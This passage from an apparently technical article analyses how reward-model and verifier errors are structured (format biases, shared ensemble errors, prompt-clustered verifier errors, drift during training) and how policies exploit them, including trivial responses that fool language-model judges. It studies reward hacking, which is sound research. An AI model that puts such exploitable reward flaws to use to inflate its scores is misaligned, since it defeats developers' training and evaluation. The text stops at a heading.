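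Gao and colleagues give the formula for a Gaussian true reward and independent Gaussian noise. If both have mean zero and the proxy reward is c, the expected true reward is

c · τ²/(τ² + σ²) = c/(1 + s²).

At s = 1, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. The formula holds for each value of c, so it also holds for the response that best-of-n selects. The highest of n independent standard normal draws averages 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. Multiplying this average by the proxy's standard deviation, τ·√(1 + s²), gives the proxy gain, and dividing the proxy gain by 1 + s² gives the true gain. The table gives all gains in units of τ.

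| n | KL (nats) | True gain, no noise | Proxy gain, s = 1 | True gain, s = 1 | True gain, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.45 |

The true gain keeps rising with n on average, however large the noise, because a higher proxy reward is always evidence of a higher true reward. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall as the proxy score rose, and they conclude that this needs an explanation other than independent Gaussian noise. They also prove an approximate version of the formula for small bounded noise that isn't Gaussian.

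The formula describes an average over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much less regular. When Gao and colleagues asked their policy what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer selected at n = 10 was "A sponge", while the one selected at n = 100 was about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Their proxy was a learned model, but independent noise would also produce reversals like this on single prompts.

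The same model predicts how much a reward model of known accuracy should lose. Wen and colleagues relate pairwise accuracy P to the ratio τ²/(τ² + σ²) and solve the relation numerically. The arctangent formula for accuracy in fact gives it in closed form:

τ²/(τ² + σ²) = sin²(π(P − 1/2)).

The square root of this ratio, sin(π(P − 1/2)), is the true gain from best-of-n as a share of the gain with a perfect reward. It is 59% for a reward model that orders 70% of pairs correctly, 71% for one that orders 75% correctly, and 95% for one that orders 90% correctly. The Gaussian model predicts the same share for every n, which makes it easy to test. If the share drops as n grows for a real reward model, the Gaussian model does not fit that reward model.

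### With a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty gives a similar result if the optimiser finds the best possible policy. For a penalty of strength β, that policy is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(true reward/β) · exp(e/β),

where π₀ is the starting policy. The derivation below assumes that the noise is frozen and that π₀ spreads its probability over so many responses that error and true reward are independent among them.

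Because the noise is independent of the true reward, exp(e/β) boosts the same proportion of good responses as of bad ones, so it does not change how much probability goes to each level of true reward. For a given β, the optimal policy therefore earns the same true reward as it would without noise. Reducing β shifts probability towards higher true rewards, so the true reward never falls. This holds for any distribution of true rewards, provided that the average of exp(e/β) is finite, which it is not for heavy-tailed errors.

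The noise instead makes the policy move further for the same result. With Gaussian rewards the cost is easy to calculate:

1. Under π₀ the true reward has variance τ² and the proxy reward has variance τ² + σ².
2. Multiplying a Gaussian density by exp(r/β) shifts its mean by its variance divided by β. The true reward therefore rises by τ²/β and the proxy reward by (τ² + σ²)/β.
3. The KL divergence is the square of the proxy's shift divided by twice its variance, which gives (τ² + σ²)/(2β²).
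4. Eliminating β gives: true gain = τ · √(2·KL)/√(1 + s²).

The true reward rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, with no peak. At 8 nats the policy gains 4τ without noise and 2.83τ at s = 1. Best-of-n comes close to this, with a gain of 2.29τ in the table at n = 1,000 and s = 1, compared with 2.43τ from the formula. Gao and colleagues found that their proxy scores also rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL, but the Gaussian model predicts the same for the true reward.

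Redrawing the noise each time a response is scored gives a steeper line. The policy's choice of response can't depend on a draw that hasn't happened yet, so the expected reward for each response is its true reward. The optimal policy is therefore the same as without noise, and the factor 1/√(1 + s²) disappears.

### Can a language model learn frozen noise?

Frozen noise could in principle mislead a policy permanently, but only if the policy learns to repeat the particular responses whose rewards the noise happened to raise, which a language model rarely has the opportunity to do.

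The size of the effect depends on how often the policy repeats itself. Let C be the probability that two responses sampled for the same prompt are identical. If ∇log π has about the same length L for all responses, frozen errors shift the gradient by a vector with mean squared length σ²CL². For fresh noise averaged over K responses, the mean squared length is σ²L²/K. The lasting bias from frozen noise is therefore no larger than the random error left after averaging fresh noise over 1/C responses.

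For a long response, 1/C is very large. If a response contained just 100 points at which the policy chose between two equally likely words, 1/C would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, far more responses than any training run samples. But if the policy answers a multiple-choice question with one of four equally likely letters, 1/C is 4 and the bias is large. The bias can also grow late in training, when a policy often settles on a few responses and repeats them.

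A language model might still learn from a response that it never writes again, because an update that makes one response more likely also makes similar responses more likely. But frozen independent noise gives those similar responses unrelated errors, so it contains no pattern that the policy could learn from one response and apply to another. If an update affects a million similar responses about equally, their average error has a standard deviation of σ/1,000.

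Frozen noise with the same σ thus affects best-of-n and reinforcement learning differently. Best-of-n selects individual responses, including those with lucky noise draws, and loses 29% of its gain at s = 1 regardless of the number of samples. A language model trained by policy gradient mostly learns more slowly. It should end up nearer the steeper line, which is for fresh noise, although random updates also increase its KL divergence without raising any reward.

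### Errors that really are like this

Some errors in real rewards are close to independent Gaussian noise. For example, a model judge's score for the same response can vary each time the judge samples its reasoning. These variations are independent and average to zero around the judge's mean score for that response. If the reward is the sum or average of many such judgements, its distribution will also be roughly Gaussian.

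An experimenter can measure this part of the error by scoring the same responses several times. If repeated scores for one response have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the true rewards of different responses to the prompt have a standard deviation of 1, then s = 0.5 and training needs about 25% more responses for the same precision. Averaging four scores per response halves s and reduces the increase to about 6%. Adding Gaussian noise is a good simulation for predictions of this kind.

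Disagreement between human annotators can behave in the same way. The standard loss for training reward models treats human choices as random, with mistakes more likely between responses of similar quality. Wen and colleagues simulate annotators with the same rule, so an annotator prefers the better response 73% of the time if the scores differ by 0.5 and 95% if they differ by 1.5. Adding independent noise to each score before comparing them gives exactly these probabilities if the noise is somewhat skewed rather than Gaussian.

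How the experimenter assigns annotators also matters. Some annotators may like long answers and others may dislike them. If each response goes to a randomly chosen annotator, these tastes vary from one rating to the next like independent noise. If the same annotator rates everything, that annotator's taste becomes a systematic error. Random assignment doesn't remove the systematic error caused by a taste that most annotators share.

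## What structure do the errors of learned reward models have?

The errors of learned reward models depend on features of the response, recur across models and across responses to the same prompt, and tend to grow as training moves the policy away from the reward model's training data. The part of the error that changes with the random seed used in training does resemble Gaussian noise. Scoring a response repeatedly reveals none of this, so researchers compare its score with the score of a nearly identical response, with other models' scores, or with the behaviour of a policy trained on the reward model.

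### Errors tied to the form of a response

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured how seven preference models react to six features: bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. They generated responses to real user prompts, kept those that had the feature, and made a second version of each without it. This gave 200 pairs per feature in which the two responses were otherwise identical. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the version with the feature, counting ties as half.

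| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |
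| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |

If the errors were independent of the text, each comparison would be a coin toss and about 95% of these figures would lie between 43 and 57, but only 4 of the 42 do.

Some reward models penalise a feature that others reward. FsfairX gave the version with emojis the higher score in only 15% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues don't list this among its biases because they count only preferences in favour of a feature, but 15% is further from 50% than the rate at which FsfairX favoured lists. A policy trained on FsfairX could gain reward by dropping emojis as well as by adding bold text.

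Whether a preference for a format is an error depends on the true reward, since a list can make an answer easier to read. People also seem to like some formatting. In votes from LMSYS Arena, where users compare the answers of two chatbots, 39% of the preferred responses contained a list, against 32% of the others. Better chatbots may use more lists, though, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of lists on users' votes. Still, a reward model that prefers bold text in 98% of pairs can hardly be separating the cases where bold text helps from those where it doesn't.

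Removing one bias can leave others in place or make them worse. OffsetBias is FsfairX trained further to reduce several known biases. Its preference for bold text is weaker than FsfairX's (77.5% against 95.5%), but its preference for lists is stronger (84% against 68.5%).

Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed all examples with bold text or lists from a set of preference data, then added pairs in which only the preferred response had the feature. Adding 0.7% of such pairs for bold text raised the reward model's preference for it from 57.5% to 88%. For lists, adding 0.14% raised the preference from 51% to 71.5%. The added labels all favoured the same feature, so they did not cancel as random labelling mistakes largely do, and the cleaned data contained no examples to contradict them. Test accuracy would probably not reveal the change, since few test pairs differ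 only in bold text.

Verifiers also make errors that depend on how an answer is written. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports an audit by Xu and colleagues of 226,000 responses that checkers had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct, and had usually been rejected because of their language, formatting or notation. Another audit in the survey tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on the same set of reference answers, rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers.

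Some trivial responses can fool a verifier that is a language model. Zhao and colleagues gave such judges responses consisting of only a single symbol or a stock opening to a piece of reasoning. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6%. These models are no longer current, but Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers this work, reports that larger judges were not reliably safer. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy against a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning, and then rephrased the policy's responses. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, which means that much of the gain came from wording.

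### Errors shared between models

If reward models erred independently, a developer could detect one model's errors by comparing its scores with another's. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how well this works. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model that differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering in a helpful dialogue and summarising news accurately, and the largest models had 3 billion parameters.

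The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The largest models for Reddit summaries chose the summary that people preferred in 71.4% of comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between models. If the models' errors were independent, two models' rate of agreement would depend only on their accuracy, so every pair would agree about equally often. But given two summaries, models with the same pretraining seed chose the same one 86% of the time, compared with 78% for models with different pretraining seeds. When choosing the best of 16 summaries, they agreed 57% of the time with the same seed and 40% with different seeds, where chance would give 6%. Models with the same pretraining seed therefore share errors that models with different seeds don't.

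These rates also allow a rough division of the scores into shared and unshared parts. Two Gaussian scores with correlation ρ order a pair of responses the same way with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Solving for ρ gives 0.90 for models with the same pretraining seed and 0.77 for models with different ones. Of the variance in a model's scores among summaries of one post,

- about 10% depends on the fine-tuning seed;
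- about 13% depends on the pretraining seed;
- about 77% is common to all 25 models.

The common 77% contains the true reward and any error that all the models share, and comparing the models with one another cannot separate the two. Taking the accuracy of 71.4% at face value, the Gaussian formula for accuracy assigns 39% of the variance to the true reward and leaves 38% for shared error. But the human labels also contain mistakes. If 19% of them were random mistakes, the true reward could account for the whole 77%. (Both figures assume that the test pairs are as hard to compare as the sampled summaries.)

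Training a policy gives clearer evidence of shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used PPO to train policies against single reward models and against ensembles of five, and then looked for changes in the policies' writing:

- In dialogue, about 8% of the responses in the human preference data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training, the share rose to roughly 50% for three of the five reward models, and for the ensemble too.
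- Reddit summaries doubled in length when the policy trained on the ensemble, and they copied longer passages from the post.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, with every member of the ensemble.

Averaging the five scores did not prevent any of this, because the members made the same mistakes.

Ensembles helped with the errors that their members didn't share. With best-of-64 on Reddit summaries, the summaries chosen by single reward models of the largest size beat the starting policy's in 85.3% of comparisons. Ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and ensembles with different pretraining seeds to 90%. In PPO training, the true reward, as judged by a larger reward model, fell with many of the single models. With ensembles that had different pretraining seeds, it fell only for the smallest models.

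That judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it was checking. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data, and found more overoptimisation. The first judge apparently had some of the same errors that the policy was exploiting. This could happen in any experiment that uses a learned gold model as the true reward.

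T5 is old and small by current standards, but more capable models also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading language models from seven families on natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones.

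All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Their mistakes on these items were also skewed towards one label, contradiction, which made up 51% of the wrong answers but only 16.5% of the correct labels. Some of the 51 items may be ambiguous, and labelling sentence pairs is a simpler task than scoring long responses. Still, the Kohli panel was more varied than most reward-model ensembles, whose members usually share a base model and training data. *CARE* (2026), which proposes a way to combine judges' scores, attributes such shared errors to causes like verbosity, style and training artefacts. The same kinds of features bias single reward models.

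### The part that most resembles noise

The errors that change with the seed are the best candidate for a Gaussian simulation. In the T5 experiment they made up about 23% of the variance in scores, so their standard deviation was about 0.55 times that of the part shared across seeds. If only the fine-tuning seed changes, the ratio is about 0.33.

These errors also behave like Gaussian noise under best-of-n. When one of the largest models chose the better of two Reddit summaries, its own score rose by 0.64 on average, and the score from models with other pretraining seeds rose by 0.49, or 76% as much. When it chose the best of 64, the gains were 2.21 and 1.68, again 76%. If the errors are independent Gaussian noise, this share should be constant and equal to the correlation between the models, which is 0.77 when estimated from the agreement rates. For the smallest models, the share fell slightly,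 from 83% to 80%. The test does not measure errors that all the models share.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured this disagreement by training ten reward models with the same settings on the same set of roughly 50,000 preference pairs. They then scored the preferred responses in four parts of RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. The variance of the ten scores for one response ranged from about 3 to 14 and was typically around 4 (a standard deviation of 2). The difference in score between the preferred and the rejected response also varied substantially from model to model, so the models differed by more than a constant.

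It is hard to choose σ from these figures. A standard deviation of 2 is large if the scores of competing responses usually differ by 1, but small if they usually differ by 10. The ten models were also not fully separate. To save memory, Banerjee and colleagues trained one full model, froze it, and trained ten output layers, or heads, on top of it, so all ten shared the same internal features and any errors in them. But the heads had only 2,060 training steps at a low learning rate. By a rough estimate, each weight could move by at most 0.02, which is about the size of a typical random starting value in such a layer, so some of the disagreement may be left over from initialisation.

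Each head multiplies 2,048 features of a response by 2,048 weights and adds up the results, so the difference between two heads is also a weighted sum of the features. Two responses with similar features therefore get nearly the same difference. Banerjee and colleagues assume in their theory that the error on each response is an independent Gaussian draw, but their own reward models can't produce errors of that kind.

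Before training a reward model, a developer doesn't know which errors it will have, so variation between seeds is random from the developer's point of view. Once the model is trained, its errors are a fixed function of the response, and similar responses have similar errors. A policy trained against that model can therefore learn its errors, which it could hardly do if they were drawn independently for each response and then frozen.

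### Errors that depend on the prompt and the true reward

Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons have an arbitrary offset in their scores for each prompt, which causes problems when models are combined. If one model gives every response to a prompt 3 points more than another does, taking the lower of their two scores always gives the second model's score. To make their models' scores comparable, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to the training loss that pulled the scores of each pair of responses towards a sum of zero.

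Verifier errors also cluster by prompt, even though verifiers don't have this freedom in their scores. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The intraclass correlation of the errors was 0.53 (confidence interval 0.50 to 0.56). This correlation is 0 if an error on one response carries no information about the rest of the group, and 1 if the verifier always errs on all eight or on none. At 0.53, the average error of a group varies as much as the average of 1.7 independent errors would. In a partial sample of 6,500 groups from the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.66.

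Such clusters can arise when a prompt's stored answer uses an unusual notation, which makes the checker reject every correct response to that prompt. But prompts also differ in difficulty, and Gupta and Joshi caution that this may explain part of the correlation. For example, a checker whose only errors are rejecting correct answers can't err on a prompt that the policy always gets wrong.

That mechanism alone has a small effect. Suppose the policy always solves half of the prompts and never solves the other half, and the checker rejects a random 10% of correct answers. The intraclass correlation is then only about 0.05. A correlation of 0.53 requires the checker's own error rate to differ greatly between prompts. Difficulty could also cause this variation if answers to hard prompts are hard to check. Whether or not difficulty is the cause, drawing noise independently for each response with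 a single σ won't reproduce the correlation.

Some verifiers fail much more often on hard prompts. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Zhou and colleagues in which a language model checked solutions without a reference answer. The model rejected 49% of the correct solutions to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

The direction of the error also depends on the true reward. On MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems, Cai and colleagues found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Even if the language model's error rates stay fixed, the average error in its reward changes sign as the policy improves. The reward is too high by 0.29 on average when 10% of the policy's answers are correct, and too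 low by 0.11 when 90% are correct.

### Errors that grow as the policy moves

Error rates usually change during training, because the policy starts to write responses unlike those the reward model learned from. The clearest early demonstration comes from simulated robots, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models for three tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. They generated the preferences from a known true reward and gave the models all the information needed to infer it. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and one on the true reward.

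| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On every task, the learned reward gave the unsuccessful policy a higher score than the successful one, so the low success rates were not caused by a failure of the training algorithm. In the reaching task, the unsuccessful policy scored 45 and the successful one 3.4, while their true rewards were −43 and −5.6.

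The feeding task shows how a reward model can be accurate on its test data and wrong elsewhere. The true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In most training examples the spoon approached from in front of the face, so its signed position predicted the preferences almost as well as the distance did. The reward model learned the signed position, so its score keeps rising as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the head. Few training examples had the spoon there, so neither the training data nor the test data exposed the mistake. The policy moved the spoon there because the score was higher.

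Test accuracy would be a poor basis for setting the noise level in a Gaussian simulation of these models. Matching the 96.6% accuracy in the reaching task would require noise of only about 0.11 times the spread of the true reward. At that noise level, the best-of-n formula predicts a loss of less than 1% of the gain.

Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. In the reaching task, the reward model received the angles and speeds of the robot's joints as inputs, although the true reward did not depend directly on them. When Tien and colleagues removed such inputs, performance improved greatly. Noise in the preferences also made reward models more likely to learn the wrong feature.

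In *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Duan and colleagues found that, in simple grid-like and simulated control tasks, a reward model could work for the policy trained alongside it yet fail to train a new policy from scratch. How badly it failed depended on the design of the reward model and the mix of behaviour in its training data. A new policy passes through situations that the original policy had stopped visiting or never reached, and the reward model may score these inaccurately.

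There is similar evidence from language models. In the T5 experiment, the reward models disagreed more about how to rank the policy's responses as PPO training went on. Agreement fell most with a weak KL penalty and between reward models with different pretraining seeds. So the part of the error that the reward models don't share also grew, and a σ measured on the starting policy's responses would have been too small later in training.

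The 2026 survey by Gupta and Joshi adds measurements of newer systems. The share of wrong solutions that Zhou and colleagues' verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote the solutions became stronger. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies on medical questions with a judge that checked each response against a list of criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that the response did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but showed no such trend with a strong one. Gupta and Joshi treat growing error as only a hypothesis for verifiers that have a reference answer, because nearly all measurements of such verifiers use a fixed set of responses.

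### How often are errors extreme?

Very large errors are extremely rare under a Gaussian but much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, and theorems about KL-penalised training give very different results for the two cases. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, measured the tails of open reward models' scores. They adapted a discrete optimisation method to search for high-scoring token sequences, because ordinary sampling rarely produces extreme scores. The results were consistent with light tails.

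Light-tailed scores only partly support the Gaussian assumption, because many light-tailed distributions are not Gaussian. The assumption is also about the reward model's errors, while the method measures its scores. A heavy-tailed error that was independent of the true reward would make the scores heavy-tailed too, so light-tailed scores are evidence against such an error. They don't rule out a heavy-tailed error that depends on the true reward and partly cancels it.

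Eisenstein and colleagues report best-of-n scores that allow a rough check of the upper tail in conditions closer to normal use. For the largest Reddit-summary models, choosing the best of 64 summaries raised the reward model's own score 3.5 times as much as choosing the better of two. Gaussian scores would give a ratio of about 4.2, and heavy tails would usually give a larger one. The upper tail of the scores therefore looks somewhat thinner than a Gaussian's, although repeated summaries among the 64 would also lower the ratio.

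Reward errors can be harmful even when their distribution has light tails. A verifier with rewards of 0 and 1 can't be wrong by more than 1, so its errors have no tails. Yet some language-model judges give full reward to a response that is only a single symbol.

### The Gaussian assumptions against the evidence

The table covers the assumptions behind independent Gaussian noise and two others that experiments often add: that different reward models err independently and that the errors stay the same during training.

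| Assumption | Evidence | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The error averages zero | One language-model verifier accepts 33.6% of wrong answers and rejects 16.2% of correct ones, so its average error depends on how good the policy is (Gupta and Joshi) | Not in general for verifiers. For reward models trained on comparisons, the level of the scores is arbitrary |
| The variance is constant | A verifier rejects 49% of correct solutions to the hardest problems and 0.6% to the easiest (Gupta and Joshi) | No |
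| The error is independent of the response | 38 of 42 measured format preferences lie outside the range that chance would usually give (Zhang and colleagues) | No |
| Errors on different responses are independent | Errors within a group of eight have a correlation of 0.53 (Xin) | No, though prompt difficulty may explain part of the correlation |
| The error is independent of the true reward | A rule-based checker rejects 10.4% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones (Gupta and Joshi) | Not for verifiers. For learned reward models it is hard to test without the true reward |
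| Different models err independently | Nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones (Kohli), and ensembles of five reward models still reward lists and long summaries (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Only for the part that depends on the seed |
| The errors stay the same as the policy changes | Reward models with 93% to 98% test accuracy produce policies that fail (Tien and colleagues) | No, though one strong judge showed no growth in error |
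| The error has a Gaussian shape | Open reward models have light-tailed scores (Kwa and colleagues), and seed-dependent errors behave like Gaussian noise up to best-of-64 (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Roughly, for the seed-dependent part. Not for verifiers with rewards of 0 and 1 |

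## Why does the structure of the error change what the policy learns?

A policy can learn a pattern that recurs in the reward's errors, but independent errors have no such pattern. If a reward model overrates every response with bold text, each of those responses pushes the policy towards bold text. Two rewards can therefore have errors of the same size, or the same pairwise accuracy, and train very different policies.

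### Splitting the error in three

Write the reward error on response y to prompt x as

e(x, y) = b(x) + h(x, f(y)) + ε(x, y),

where f(y) lists features of the response, such as its length or whether it contains a list.

- b(x) is the prompt-level offset, the average error over all the responses that the policy writes to x.
- h(x, f(y)) is the feature part, the average error among responses with the features f(y), minus b(x).
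- ε(x, y) is the remainder, which averages zero for every combination of features.

Any error splits this way by definition, so the only substantive assumption is that ε is independent across responses. If it isn't, f(y) is missing a relevant feature. The split also depends on the policy, because b(x) is an average over the policy's current responses. If a format that earns a bonus spreads from 1% of responses to all of them, the bonus moves from the feature part into the offset.

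GRPO removes the offset when it subtracts the group mean. For example, if four responses to one prompt have true rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, adding the same offset to each leaves their advantages at +1, −1, +1 and −1. The subtraction does not remove the feature part of the error.

Now suppose the last response, which is wrong, has a feature that adds 2 to the proxy. The rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the advantages become 0, −1.4, 0 and +1.4. GRPO pushes the policy towards this wrong response, and the policy learns nothing from the two correct ones. On the next prompt, the same feature pushes the policy in the same direction. The remainder of the error has no consistent direction so, clipping aside, it adds variance to the updates without changing their average direction.

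Shang and colleagues derive a formula that shows how an error spreads from one response to others. In their simplified policy, each response y has a vector of features φ(y), and its probability is proportional to exp(⟨φ(y), θ⟩), where θ holds the policy's parameters and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. Under exact gradient training, the log-probability of y, up to a constant shared by all responses, grows at the rate

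Σ π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where the sum runs over all responses z, including y, and A(z) is the proxy reward of z minus the policy's average proxy reward. The offset drops out of A(z). The inner product is large when z and y have features in common, so overrating z also makes similar responses more likely. Independent errors on many similar responses largely cancel in the sum, whereas errors caused by a shared feature all have the same sign and add up.

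To see how quickly the feature part overtakes the remainder, suppose that one parameter controls the log-odds that a response has a feature, that a share q of responses have it, and that it adds an amount a to the proxy.

1. Over N responses, the feature part pushes the log-odds up by N·a·q(1 − q), times the learning rate.
2. The remainder, with standard deviation σ, pushes them up or down at random. This push has a standard deviation of √N·σ·√(q(1 − q)), times the learning rate.
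3. Dividing the first by the second gives √N·a·√(q(1 − q))/σ.

The standard deviation of the feature part is a·√(q(1 − q)), so the ratio is √N times the feature part's standard deviation divided by the remainder's. If the feature part has a tenth of the remainder's standard deviation, and so 1% of its variance, its push equals the remainder's after 100 responses and is ten times as large after 10,000. An experimenter who measured only the total size of the error would hardly notice the feature part.

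Analyses of reward noise often treat all of the error as random. *Learning to Present* (2026), which trains a language model to make slides, models the evaluation errors within a group as independent Gaussian noise. It combines several reward components and calculates a total noise of about 0.03, a tenth of the noise in any single component judged by a language model. The calculation is sound for errors that the components don't share. If all the components favoured crowded slides, for example, averaging would not reduce that error, and training would push the policy towards crowded slides however small the random noise was.

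Correlated errors within a prompt are harmless only if the error is the same for every response. For example, a checker that can't read the stored answer to a prompt may reject every correct response. If half of the group is correct, the errors are −1 on the correct responses and 0 on the wrong ones. Every reward is then 0, and the policy learns nothing from the group. Xin found that verifier errors are strongly correlated within a group, but we can't tell from that correlation alone how much harm they do.

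### A feature on 1% of responses

When part of the reward error depends on a feature of the response, the result can be far from what a Gaussian model of the error predicts. For example, suppose true quality is standard normal and 1% of responses have a feature, unrelated to quality, that adds 5 to the proxy reward.

By the usual measures, this is a good reward. Its error has a standard deviation of 5·√(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.5. It can put two responses in the wrong order only if exactly one of them has the feature, which happens in 1.98% of pairs. In those pairs, the response with the feature nearly always gets the higher reward, but it is the worse response half of the time, so pairwise accuracy is about 99.0%.

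The table gives the average true reward of the response that best-of-n selects. It compares the example with independent Gaussian noise of the same variance (s = 0.5) and with Gaussian noise of the same pairwise accuracy (99.0%). By the arctangent formula, that accuracy requires s = 0.03.

| n | 1% feature | Gaussian, same variance | Gaussian, same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 1.54 |
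| 25 | 1.55 | 1.76 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 2.25 | 2.51 |
| 200 | 0.86 | 2.46 | 2.74 |
| 1,000 | 1.51 | 2.90 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 2.51 | 3.45 | 3.85 |

Gaussian noise with the same variance as the proxy's error predicts the gain almost exactly at n = 10, but predicts nearly three times the actual gain at n = 200. Matching the accuracy instead makes the prediction worse, because the simulated proxy is then almost perfect. Tuning σ afterwards doesn't help either, because the value that reproduces the true reward changes with n. It is about 0.5 at n = 10, 2 at n = 100, 3 at n = 200 and 1.2 at n = 10,000.

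The figure for n = 100 comes from counting the responses with the feature.

1. In 37% of samples none of the 100 responses has it. The best response then wins, with an average quality of 2.51, and these samples contribute 0.92 to the average.
2. In the other 63% at least one response has it. That response typically scores about 5, while the best of the rest scores about 2.5, so a response with the feature nearly always wins.
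3. If there is only one such response, its average quality is 0. If there are two, the better one wins, with an average of 0.56, and so on. Together these samples contribute 0.18.
4. Occasionally a response without the feature wins anyway, which adds 0.02. The total is 1.12.

The true reward peaks at about n = 25. As n grows further, samples without the feature become rarer and the true reward falls, reaching its lowest value of 0.85 around n = 240.

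Quality then recovers as n grows. A sample of 1,000 contains about ten responses with the feature. They all have the same bonus, so the one with the highest quality wins. At this scale, best-of-n on the proxy works much like best-of-(n/100) on a perfect reward. It wastes 99% of the samples, but quality keeps improving and passes its earlier peak at about n = 1,100.

Average response quality varies with proxy score in the same shape. Responses that score 2.75 have an average quality of 2.58, because few of them have the feature. Nearly all responses that score 4 have it, and their average quality is −0.74, below that of a randomly chosen response. The average is back to 2.5 at a score of 7.5. Under independent Gaussian noise, expected quality always rises with the score.

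The true reward recovers only if the responses with the feature still vary in quality. If the feature were a trick that replaced the answer, such as the single symbols that fool some language-model judges, every response with it would be equally worthless. Selecting among those responses would not raise the true reward, however large n became.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that seems to rule out such a recovery. They claim that, for best-of-n and similar methods, any bounded, non-negative true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. The 1% example contradicts this. Cutting off quality at −10 and +10 and then adding 10 makes it bounded and non-negative without visibly changing the curve, which still changes direction twice. For best-of-n, the claim holds if the average true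 reward rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases. The example fits their wider point that a rise and then a fall in true reward is a normal result of selecting on a flawed proxy.

### The same feature in policy training

Training the policy on this proxy gives a different curve from best-of-n. Because the feature is unrelated to quality, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β still raises average quality by 1/β, as it would without the error. It also multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(5/β).

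At β = 1, quality rises by 1 and the share of responses with the feature rises from 1% to 60%. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point is 2.6 nats, of which 2.1 come from the feature. With a perfect reward, the same divergence would have raised quality by 2.3. Lowering β further never reduces the true reward. The divergence wasted on the feature can reach at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, when every response has the feature.

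The true reward does fall if the feature comes with lower quality. Suppose the reward model still scores responses with the feature 5 points higher, but their true reward is 2 points lower. The average true reward rises from −0.02 before training to 0.28 at β = 2, then falls to −0.20 at β = 1. So under a KL penalty, the optimal policy overoptimises only if the error depends on the true reward, whereas best-of-n can overoptimise even when the two are independent.

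In actual training, the policy also takes time to learn the feature. In the one-parameter model above, the gradient towards it is proportional to q(1 − q), which is about 25 times as large when half of the responses have the feature as when 1% do. If the policy follows the exact gradient, going from 1% to 2% takes nearly half of the time needed to go from 1% to 50%. A short run could therefore match a Gaussian simulation well but end shortly before the feature becomes common.

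### Gaussian noise whose size varies

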